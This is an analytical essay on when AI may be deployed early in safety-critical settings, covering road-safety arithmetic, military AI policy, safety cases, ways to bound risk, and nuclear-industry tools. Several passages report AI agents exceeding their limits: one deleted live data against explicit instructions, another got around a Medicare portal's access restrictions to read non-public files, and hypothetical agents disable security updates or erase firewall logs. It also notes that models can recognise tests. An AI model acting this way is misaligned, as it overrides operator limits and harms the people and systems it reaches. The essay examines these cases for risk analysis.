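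These figures are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user supplies the assumptions about how fast people buy the cars and how fast the cars improve, and the model works out the deaths that follow. A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that human drivers would go on killing 37,000 people a year, roughly the American toll in 2016, and that the cars' share of traffic and their safety both rise in a straight line. Then

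lives saved in a year = 37,000 × share of miles driven by the cars × reduction in the death rate

Adding up the years to 2070 gives these totals:

| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| On sale in 2020, 10% safer than humans, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 777,000 |
| On sale in 2040, 90% safer | 400,000 |
| On sale in 2035, 90% safer, because testing alone taught the developers as much as use | 533,000 |
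| On sale in 2020, 10% safer, never improving | 89,000 |
| On sale in 2020, 10% more dangerous than humans, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 771,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, which assumed that travel and deaths would grow, but early introduction still saves almost twice as many lives as waiting until 2040. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still imperfect. Starting early saves more lives mainly because more people own the cars by the time they are very safe.

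Deploying the cars early would save 377,000 more lives than waiting. If developers could reach the same standard by 2035 through testing alone, the advantage over waiting until then would be 244,000 lives. So about a third of the advantage depends on premise 2, that the cars improve by being in use. The case depends even more heavily on premise 4. If the cars went on sale early and never improved, they would save fewer than a quarter as many lives as those introduced in 2040.

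Cars that begin 10% more dangerous than human drivers do almost as well as cars that begin 10% safer. They would cause about 28 extra deaths before becoming as safe as human drivers, and by 2070 would have saved 371,000 more people than a policy of waiting. Kalra and Groves did not propose selling such cars, but the same arithmetic would support it, and some of those 28 people would be pedestrians who had never agreed to the experiment. An operator who relies on this kind of calculation still has to address premise 5.

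Kalra herself did not conclude that regulators should admit the cars the moment they beat the average driver. She thought the right point lay somewhere between that and near perfection, because a public backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry. The researchers also pointed out that nobody had an accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, when the work came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on it.)

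Premise 1 is weaker for most operators of safety-critical systems than it is for car makers. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so a modest improvement saves many lives. Nuclear stations already have very few fatal accidents, and a language model that drafts inspection reports there will mostly save money and staff time. Those savings are worthwhile, but if the utility waits a year, it loses only a year of them. Clinics with too few doctors have a better argument, since a tool like Penda Health's could catch mistakes that may harm patients. Each operator has to say what happens now, without the AI, and who suffers as a result.

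### When the cost is losing a race

The US armed forces defend premise 1 on different grounds, arguing that delay may give an enemy an advantage. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. The memorandum describes military AI as a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it intend.

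Several orders follow from this judgement. The department's chief digital and AI office must arrange with vendors to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this must be a primary criterion for buying future models. The office must measure how fast seven flagship projects deploy AI, and the projects' monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary must focus on those figures. A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

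That authority appears to cover MIL-STD-882E, including its rules on accepting risk. Even without a waiver, 30 days would leave the engineers little time to work out what risk an official should accept with each new model.

The reasoning has some force. A commander who waits a year for a better model may be attacked in the meantime by an enemy using the model the commander turned down, a risk that a hospital is unlikely to face. Soldiers also need time to learn how to fight with a new tool, and the memorandum calls for feedback from the field within days. One of its seven projects would build better simulations, so the department isn't relying on live use alone.

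But a race matters much more to some tasks than to others. The memorandum covers a general assistant for three million military and civilian staff, agents for office work, and an "Agent Network" that would support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. No enemy gains much if the department takes another six months to automate its travel claims. Early use may still be reasonable there because errors do little harm and someone can correct them, but the race adds almost no reason for it. The race is a much stronger reason for early use in defence against drones or cyber attacks, where a few seconds can decide the outcome.

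Targeting is the hardest case because speed may be worth more there than anywhere else, but a mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops and cannot be undone. In the sum, a race raises *B* but does not change *H*. The memorandum treats the comparison as settled for the whole department, but the answer probably differs between a tool officers use to plan a week ahead and one that ranks targets during a battle.

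The race also does not show that the department should always want the newest model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed fewer of Li and colleagues' office tasks on the first attempt than its predecessor did. The unclassified text requires measures of deployment speed, usage, mission impact and the models' "objectivity", but it does not require a count of errors or accidents, which an organisation that accepts risk in order to learn should count first.

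### What only use can teach

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, long argued that people learn to be safe by taking risks. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against error. He argued that such a rule would stop all new activity and would have ended the development of the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because somebody can always think of another hypothetical accident to rule out.

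Wildavsky developed the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). In the review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky contrasted two strategies. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to prevent errors. Under resilience, many people try things independently, and society keeps enough in reserve to recover when a trial goes wrong. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, and wanted policymakers to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by whether it does any harm.

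He gave three reasons. Nobody can be certain what a new technology will do. The same things bring both safety and harm, so banning a hazard also gives up whatever protection it offers. And a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, because a system whose parts never face danger cannot adapt to new dangers. Even precautions can be dangerous. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, pointed out that every safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create a new threat.

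Wildavsky also put limits on his argument, and several of them apply to general-purpose AI. He accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Engineers already know that language models invent plausible facts, so a utility doesn't need to rediscover this on a live pump. He wrote in his letter that even a resilient society should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

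Wildavsky's last limit concerns variety. He was willing to let nuclear power compete with other sources of energy, but said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry. Short adds that backups divide a risk only if they fail independently. If fifty water companies each try a different tool, they are running fifty trials, and the others can learn from whichever one goes wrong. If all fifty use the same model with similar instructions, one flaw could affect every site at once, which would be a common-cause failure. Wildavsky's case for decentralised trials does not support that arrangement.

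Short accepted much of the argument but thought that Wildavsky had pushed it too far. Wildavsky inferred from society's growing safety that the benefits of new hazards must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many of these hazards were not new. Scientists had discovered them through public health research and monitoring that governments supported to anticipate harm. Short also complained that Wildavsky valued experience over theory. He added that people harmed by others' errors would take little comfort from the benefits to society. The point about theory applies well to AI, because researchers who study why models fail can make them safer without putting them in a control room.

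Premise 2 also has a statistical argument behind it. Suppose that a system has run *n* independent trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *r*, an engineer needs

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*r*

The factory in the earlier example would need about 30,000 pieces of repair advice in a row without a dangerous one to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are dangerous. At 2,000 pieces a year, this would take 15 years. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Showing how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

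Wider use would produce this evidence sooner, but it would expose more people to risk, and the evidence would include how many of them died. The factory's engineers could do better by giving the model questions from old repair records. The model would answer all 30,000 within days, though checking the answers would take much longer. An operator therefore has to expose people only if it can't get realistic cases another way.

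AI developers make a version of Wildavsky's argument. OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

This is a better argument for OpenAI than for a power station. A developer with hundreds of millions of users learns quickly, mostly from failures that do little damage, such as a bug in someone's spreadsheet. The station's own use would add very little to what the developer learns. The utility can wait a year while others use the model, then buy an improved version without having put its reactor at risk. RAND's car makers could not do this, because their cars had to learn on the roads where people would drive them. However, OpenAI's other customers cannot teach the utility about its own station,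 such as whether its night shift reads the model's warnings or whether the model can make sense of hand-corrected drawings from the 1970s.

### Learning without exposing anyone

The main objection to premise 2 is that an operator can learn most of this safely. It can test the model in a simulator. It can run the model in shadow mode, on live data but with no effect on the plant, and compare its outputs with what people did. It can also begin with tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as tidying up shift notes.

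A medical example shows how much researchers can find and fix using only records. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a purpose-built model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs is a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure and can seriously harm a patient if the dose changes suddenly. The researchers compared the model's recommendations with clinicians' decisions in the same 2,160 cases. The clinicians had made a large change between consecutive doses in 3% of cases, and the model recommended one in 35%. After the researchers changed the model's training to penalise sudden changes, the model's figure fell to 8%.

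The records could not show whether patients would have done better on the model's doses, because they contain only the results of the doses clinicians gave. Shadow mode has the same weakness. If a model recommends running a pump for another month and the engineers replace it instead, nobody finds out whether the old pump would have failed.

Safe tests may also miss how people behave. Habli and colleagues give an example from a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. The official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a nurse may start on a doctor's word and receive the prescription afterwards. AI software that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment. The study's researchers learned this by examining how staff already worked, so it did not take a trial to find out either. But no one can observe in advance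 how nurses will behave after six months with a tool that is nearly always right. In shadow mode, nurses never see the tool's advice, so they cannot come to rely on it.

Premise 2 therefore applies to less knowledge than its supporters suggest. Before a trial, an operator could list what it hopes to learn and cross out whatever a simulator, old records or low-stakes work could teach. Only the remainder belongs in *V*. For the pump-scheduling agent, the remainder might be how planners respond when the agent disagrees with them, and the company could learn this at one pumping station with a spare pump. Such a trial would fit Wildavsky's view that people should "sample the unknown in small doses".

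### Simpler tools

Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI systems at Delft University of Technology, disputes premise 1. Operators usually judge what they would lose without a general-purpose model by comparing it with doing nothing. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that in many safety-critical settings the more logical choice may be a less complex model or another solution that engineers can specify and analyse. The benefit of the general-purpose model is then only its improvement over that alternative, which may be very little.

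Dobbe bases this on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. System safety treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and surroundings, so no component can be safe by itself. Leveson also describes a "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limits, so designers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the program should do or should never do. Dobbe sees large language models as the extreme case, because developers build them for no particular setting and then add filters when problems appear. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can state what safety requires until they know what the system is for.

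His own account of reliability allows a reply. He argues that a perfectly reliable component can still contribute to harm, and that an unreliable one can be part of a safe system. Pilots, for example, use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because they also receive live measurements and know how to respond to a sudden change. A language model could be used in the same way in a plant whose other equipment and staff keep the model's mistakes from becoming dangerous. The oxymoron then applies to a developer who calls a model safe for every purpose, but not to a utility that shows its plant is safe when it uses the model for one purpose.

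The choice also depends on whether a simpler tool exists. The weld-inspection network does a narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly, and replacing it with a chatbot would make little sense. But no simple program can read 40 years of inspection reports written in prose by several people and find every mention of a recurring leak. Dobbe's objection is very strong for direct control of equipment, where conventional controllers work well, and much weaker for documents. Planning falls in between, and operators should have to show why a conventional planning program would be inadequate.

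### Containment before efficiency

On 1 May 2026 six government cyber security agencies in the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until standards and testing methods mature, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

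The agencies do not deny that agents are useful, although they suggest that a company might do better to drop a pointless repetitive task than to automate it. They support part of premise 2, since they say that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. They reject premise 3 for anything beyond low-risk work, because they think nobody can yet assume that the harm an agent does will stay limited.

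In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart. In another, an agent allowed to change any file so that it can install software patches might also delete the firewall's logs at a malicious employee's request. Good conduct in a test does not establish a limit either, because models can sometimes recognise tests.

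Instructions are a poor substitute for such a limit. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an agent that deleted a technology company's live data while trying to fix a problem, despite explicit instructions not to guess or run destructive commands.

A supporter of early use could reply that if everybody keeps to low-risk tasks, nobody will learn how agents perform in riskier ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners partly answer this by recommending phased deployment, in which an operator gives an agent more access and autonomy as evidence accumulates, and takes them away after failures. They do not say what evidence would justify moving an agent from low-risk work to work that could hurt someone.

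Organisations have already gone further than the advice. When announcing it, CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among the six, said that organisations were increasingly integrating agents into mission-critical environments. Less than four months after the Secretary had told the Department of War that moving too slowly was the greater risk, the National Security Agency, which is part of that department and another of the six, was advising organisations to put containment ahead of efficiency. The two documents agree on experiments with office work but conflict over agents in the kill chain, which is not a low-risk task.

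### Making the case before use

Safety engineers at the University of York object to premise 2 for other reasons. They work with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear regulators adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed after their own disasters.

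Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that researchers have begun to sketch for advanced AI models. Many of these argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft maker could not argue this way. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system goes out of service, recording each hazard, what the engineers did about it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

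On this view, an operator cannot deploy a model of unknown safety and rely on its use to justify the deployment. Use can still improve the safety case, which Habli and colleagues describe as something engineers revise as they learn how the system performs. But the operator has to state beforehand what would count as safe enough. One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. Its designers required it to find 95% of the active fires it photographs in the area of interest, and required the wider service to locate each fire to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Without figures like these, a trial has no criterion for failure, and the operator can describe almost any result as a useful lesson.

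Their approach also covers premise 5. The argument has to show that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly and that no group bears only the risks.

The method has two weaknesses. First, Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and that they can become a bureaucratic exercise, as happened with the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Second, an operator of general-purpose AI did not design the model and usually cannot see how the developer trained it, so it cannot argue from careful decisions made during the model's development. It can make that kind of argument only about the harness and the job it gives the model, which it designs itself.

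Wildavsky might have called the demand for a safety case another form of trial without error. That criticism would be fair if the engineers wanted proof that nothing could go wrong, but a safety case only has to be strong enough for the use in question. A utility that tries a model on maintenance notes could write a short one, arguing mainly that an engineer can throw away a bad note. To let an agent open valves, the utility would have to show what stops the agent from opening the wrong one, which a year without an accident would not establish.

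## What makes a risk bounded

The case for early use depends on the harm staying bounded while the operator learns. A risk is bounded if something limits the worst outcome no matter how the AI behaves. Suppose a water company lets an agent set the pressure in a main, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 10 bar. The valve keeps the main from bursting even if the agent tries to set the pressure to 80 bar.

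More exactly, let *b* be any sequence of outputs that the AI could produce, including the worst, and let *H*(*b*) be the harm that follows. The risk is bounded at a level *L* if

*H*(*b*) ≤ *L* for every *b*

A risk is bounded if the harm cannot exceed a limit *L*, and merely unlikely if there is only a small chance that it will. The two claims need different evidence. Suppose an AI agent sets the pressure in a water main. A record of 10,000 safe choices is evidence that a burst is unlikely, but it doesn't limit the damage if one happens, and it loses most of its value when the vendor replaces the model. A pressure-relief valve works just as well with the new model, or with an agent that an attacker has taken over.

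Valves can stick, so the risk is bounded only while the valve works. The company now needs to know the probability that the valve will fail instead of the probability that the AI will fail, and engineers can measure this by testing valves. This helps only if the valve is independent of the AI. If the AI also schedules the valve's maintenance, one fault in the model could both raise the pressure and leave the valve stuck.

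A bounded risk can also be intolerable. Even if a cap limits an accident to 50 deaths, HSE would want to know how often such an accident could happen. An operator who calls a risk bounded should therefore be able to name the cap and give a figure for *L*.

### Four caps

An operator can cap four things:

- the harm one action can do, as when a purchasing system rejects any order above £1,000
- the number of actions, as when a counter outside the model stops the agent after 10
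- the time before somebody notices a fault and stops the agent
- the number of sites or people exposed, as when the company uses the agent at only one pumping station

For a single site, a simple ceiling follows:

worst total harm ≤ *r* × *T* × *h*

Here *r* is the number of actions an hour, *T* is the longest time it could take to detect a fault and stop the agent, and *h* is the worst harm one action can do. If the agent must stop for review after *N* actions, *N* replaces *r* × *T* whenever *N* is smaller. If several sites use the same agent, the company multiplies the result by the number of sites.

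Suppose the agent issues 40 work orders an hour and the company needs three hours to stop it. It could issue 120 bad orders in that time. A hard limit of 10 orders before review would reduce that to 10, and the agent would reach the limit in 15 minutes. The table assumes that a bad order does at most £5,000 of damage.

| Arrangement | Most bad orders | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 orders an hour, three hours to stop | 120 | £600,000 |
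| 40 orders an hour, half an hour to stop | 20 | £100,000 |
| Hard limit of 10 before review | 10 | £50,000 |
| Hard limit of 10, and no order can do more than £1,000 of damage | 10 | £10,000 |
| Hard limit of 10 at each of 20 stations | 200 | £1,000,000 |

The ceiling is calculated as if every action were bad, so it needs no estimate of how often the model fails. This makes it useful for language models, whose failure rates are hard to establish. Because the ceiling doesn't forecast harm, the company would still want an estimate of the expected harm for its ALARP argument.

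A limit on time is usually the least reliable of the four, because it works only if somebody notices the fault, and many of the failures in Li and colleagues' office tasks were hard to notice. *T* also has to be the longest plausible time, not the average. If nobody looks at the work orders between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, *T* is 62 hours and the agent could issue 2,480 bad orders.

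A counter works without detecting a fault, so it is more dependable, but only up to the first review. If the reviewer approves a bad batch, the count starts again. A reviewer who misses the fault one time in five would let a third batch of 10 go ahead in 1 case out of 25, if the two misses were independent. The misses probably would not be independent, since someone who overlooks a mistake once tends to overlook it again.

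### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling is most useful when the company can undo the bad actions after stopping the agent. It can cancel a work order, but it cannot take back untreated sewage released into a river, and a hospital cannot take back a fatal dose. The inequality still holds for irreversible acts, but stopping the agent quickly does little good. Even if the time to stop fell from three hours to five minutes, an agent that acts 40 times an hour could still take three actions, and one may be enough to cause the harm. For these acts, the operator has to limit *h* itself, withhold the act from the agent, or have a person approve each one beforehand.

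Some harms keep growing after the agent has stopped. Suppose an agent writes a wrong torque setting into one maintenance procedure, and each document containing the error leads staff to write one more every week. After ten weeks, 1,024 documents contain the error, although the agent acted only once. Power cuts can spread similarly when the loss of one line overloads neighbouring lines. In such cases, the operator has to count the harm until someone contains it, which may be long after the AI is switched off.

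Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Taking either of two cooling pumps out of service does no harm, so an engineer might set *h* at zero for both. Multiplying by zero then gives a ceiling of zero, even though an agent that took both pumps out of service at once could wreck the equipment they cool. The engineer should therefore work out the worst harm each action could cause, given everything else the agent might already have done.

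A cap on how many sites can fail at once does not hold if a common cause can make them all fail together. Suppose 50 water companies each have a 1 in 100 chance a year of a serious failure caused by their model. They will average one failure every two years between them, whether they use 50 unrelated models or share one. If the models are unrelated, the chance that ten or more companies fail in the same year is less than 1 in 10 billion. If they share a model with a flaw that affects them all, all 50 fail together about once a century. Each company could correctly calculate the ceiling on its own harm without anyone calculating the total. Companies that expect to borrow repair crews from their neighbours would also find those crews busy with their own repairs.

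When companies share a model, the first to find the flaw can warn the other 49, and the vendor can withdraw the model everywhere. Sharing therefore exposes more sites but may shorten the time it takes to stop, provided someone notices the flaw before it does serious damage.

### NIVA and the nuclear fleet

Paperwork in nuclear plants is a hard case for this definition because people operate, repair and license the plants according to their documents, even though the documents don't directly control any equipment.

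Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, announced in November 2024 that it had installed a generative AI tool at the state's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Trey Lauderdale, the company's chief executive, said he wanted to help them look things up faster, but there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that point.

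The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute then held a competition for a tool that every plant could use, and chose Atomic Canyon, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. The result was the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced on 18 August that NIVA was available to all commercial nuclear plants that belong to the three bodies.

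Sources disagree on the size of the fleet at Constellation Energy, an early user in the pilot. Atomic Canyon's announcement puts Constellation's portfolio at 26 reactors in six states. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that Constellation operates 21 reactors at 12 plants. The larger figure probably includes reactors in New Jersey and Texas that Constellation partly owns but other companies run, and one in Pennsylvania that it is working to restart. The smaller figure is better for judging how widely Constellation could have tested NIVA.

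*IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, reported in October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) shows that this count includes tools other than NIVA. A rival company, Nuclearn, claims over 65 US partners for its products. According to the magazine, both companies' tools report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

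NIVA currently has two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions using regulations, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning, so an engineer who asks about a sticking valve can find a report that calls it "slow to close". NIVA's search models, which were trained on more than 53 million pages of documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), find the relevant passages, and generative AI then writes the answer. Atomic Canyon cites that training to distinguish NIVA from general-purpose AI, but the written answer can go wrong in as many ways as a chatbot's.

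NIVA's makers argue that the risk is contained because NIVA finds information, cites the record behind each answer, and leaves the decision to a person. The citations are useful, but they don't put an upper limit on the risk, because an engineer can use them to check only the statements NIVA makes. If NIVA leaves out the one past event in which a certain type of valve jammed, the engineer has no citation to check.

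The plant's own safety barriers are the main limit on the harm NIVA can cause. Nuclear engineers practise defence in depth, placing several different barriers between a fault and a release of radiation. NIVA has no control over automatic shutdown systems or containment buildings, so a bad answer about a pump should not be able to cause a major release. But these barriers do not protect a technician who opens a pressurised pipe on bad advice. The risk from NIVA is therefore bounded at the death of a few workers, but only as long as nobody uses its answers to alter the barriers.

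There is almost no cap on the number of sites an error could affect. If NIVA misreads a standard, staff at every station who ask about it could get the same wrong answer. The pilot limited exposure for six months, but the launch removed that limit.

Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant and plans a pilot for late 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it will guide staff through equipment problems step by step and suggest what may have failed, with citations for engineers to verify before they touch anything. The barriers around the reactor stay the same, but a wrong suggestion could lead more directly to a physical act than a wrong search result could. To cap the harm to workers, the plant has to rely on its ordinary precautions, such as isolating a pump and releasing its pressure before anyone opens it. Those precautions work even if the diagnosis is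 wrong, unless the assistant also tells the staff which pump to isolate.

### When a drafting error becomes a plant error

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) reject the idea that nuclear paperwork is a safe place to begin using AI. Writing for the AI Now Institute nine months before NIVA's launch, they mainly addressed proposals to have language models draft licensing documents. A licence applicant has to identify what could go wrong at a plant, compare ways to prevent it, and explain why the resulting design is safe. The documents record that reasoning, and Guerra and Khlaaf say their purpose is to ensure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them.

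The first of their two objections is that a model could misstate a dose limit or leave out a hazard in text that looks compliant, and the mistake could pass from the document into the plant. They doubt that human review would catch it, because people tend to trust automated output and even experts struggle to spot subtle omissions in fluent prose. Checking properly might take longer than writing the document unaided. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

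Some of this evidence is out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but today's models are much stronger, and licensing tools look up their sources instead of relying on memory. The programming study also has little bearing on safety analysis. Their point about review is stronger, because a more accurate model gives the reviewer fewer mistakes to find and so less reason to stay alert.

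Their second objection would apply even if the model made no mistakes. If engineers receive a finished analysis, they may never work through the hazards themselves, and the company could have a correct document that nobody there fully understands. In an emergency the document does not cover, staff would need their own understanding more than the text. A supporter of the tools could plausibly answer that engineers also learn by criticising a draft, and that less typing leaves more time for analysis. A NASA review that Guerra and Khlaaf discuss found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it in this kind of work.

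### A licence draft in one day

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced a test of such a tool in March. Gordian, made by Everstar, took one day to turn a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages in the form of an NRC licence application. The department says a team normally needs four to six weeks, though its comparison leaves out the time an expert spent checking the result.

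The expert reviewed the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department said the draft showed "quality, rigor, and depth" and that the tool identified gaps in its own information. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports a more modest verdict from the reviewer, who found the text consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. A department spokesperson said the draft was incomplete because its source documents were preliminary.

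The spokesperson also said that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Guerra and Khlaaf worry about this kind of error. Suppose a coolant normally runs at up to 300°C and must never exceed 340°C. If a draft gives 300°C as the safety limit, the plant may shut down when it doesn't need to. If it gives 340°C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the plant with no margin. Both numbers appear in the source documents, so a reviewer who checks only that each number has a citation would find nothing wrong.

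The test answers part of the objection about understanding. Experts had written both the safety analysis that Gordian converted and the instructions for each step of the conversion, so people had already done much of the thinking. The objection would be stronger if a model produced the original analysis, and the department plans to extend the method to preliminary safety analyses.

A draft can't hurt anyone until someone builds a reactor from it. Before then, the safeguards are the expert's review and then the regulator's. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI gets a draft perhaps 70% to 90% of the way and that the expert remains responsible. If that were the share of correct pages in a 208-page draft, about 20 to 60 pages would need work, and the expert would have to find them. The department wants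 a second AI agent to check drafts against NRC guidance. If that agent runs on the same model as the tool that wrote the draft, it may have the same blind spots and miss the tool's errors, which would be a common-cause failure.

By the definition above, the risk from AI-drafted licensing documents is not bounded, because engineers design the reactor's physical barriers from the safety analysis. Once the reactor is running, those barriers would normally limit the harm from a bad document, as they do with NIVA. But if a draft contains the wrong temperature limit and both reviews miss it, engineers could set the automatic shutdown too high. The AI's mistake would then have weakened a barrier that was supposed to limit its harm. Good reviewers may make an accident very unlikely, but that is a different claim from saying the risk is bounded, and it needs different evidence.

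An applicant could make the risk bounded again by not using the model for the numbers that set the barriers. Engineers would take every safety limit directly from an approved calculation, and the model would write only the surrounding text. This would save less time, but probably not much less.

A project at the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory will similarly use a language model to link existing simulations of how heat moves through nuclear fuel and pass data between them, while established software calculates the physics. This limits what the model can get wrong, although it could still pass the wrong data to a sound program. The researchers also hope to run fewer costly physical experiments. They should be careful about which ones they drop, because an experiment is a check that does not depend on the model.

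A risk also stays bounded only while the arrangement that limits it remains in place. NIVA has no access to a reactor's controls today, but 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that an Energy Department scientist has described a future in which AI shapes nuclear energy.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files without permission on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When the site blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent got around the restrictions.

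Nobody appears to have been directly harmed when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The absence of those records limited the harm regardless of how the agent behaved. The access restrictions were also supposed to limit it, but they failed. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent saw patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that three other government health-related websites might have been affected, though investigators had not confirmed this.

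The limit on time failed more badly. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days later. The government's own systems had not detected it. An agent acting 40 times an hour could take 51,840 actions in 54 days. This one presumably stopped much sooner, when its test ended, but if so, detection did nothing to limit the number of actions.

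OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox for disclosures. It said it had spent the month since discovering the breach "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency.

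Looking up health statistics would count as low-risk work under almost any policy, including the advice that Australia's cyber security centre had published seven weeks before the breach. But the agent had an internet connection and could reach systems unrelated to its task. An operator who calculates *h* from the job description will therefore set it too low. The calculation has to start from everything the agent can reach, and *T* has to include the days that a warning may sit in someone's inbox.

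## Technical limits around the model

An operator can cap the harm an AI agent does by restricting what it can access, what it can change and how quickly, and by keeping simpler equipment ready to take over. These limits are part of the harness, and they bound the risk only if ordinary software or hardware enforces them.

### What the agent can reach

With read-only access, an agent can look at data but not change them. A maintenance agent could read every vibration sensor in a pumping station but could not start a pump. Read-only access blocks wrong commands, whether they result from the model's own mistakes or from instructions an attacker has hidden in a document it reads. It would have protected the live data that a technology company's agent deleted despite its instructions. It does not prevent bad advice or protect confidential data. In the Medicare breach, the agent read files that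 were closed to the public.

Narrow permissions let an agent act only in ways that engineers have listed. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists planning the work of a lunar rover modelled on NASA's VIPER mission. A conventional program plans the route. The language model can look up documents and call a short list of tools, such as one that reruns the planner with a new start time, but it cannot override the planner. Some tools also have their own checks. The start-time tool rejects any time that would leave part of the work site in shadow during the next 24 hours, because the rover runs on sunlight. Another tool lets the scientist choose three drilling sites from ten candidates. There are only 720 possible choices, counting the order of the visits, so a program can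 examine every one.

In tests, 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's output, so about 1 in 11 was not. A wrong description could still lead a scientist to pick a worse route. Ho and colleagues had told the model in its prompt to base every factual claim on a tool's result or the user's question. That instruction did not prevent the unfaithful answers, but the model could not go beyond its list of tools.

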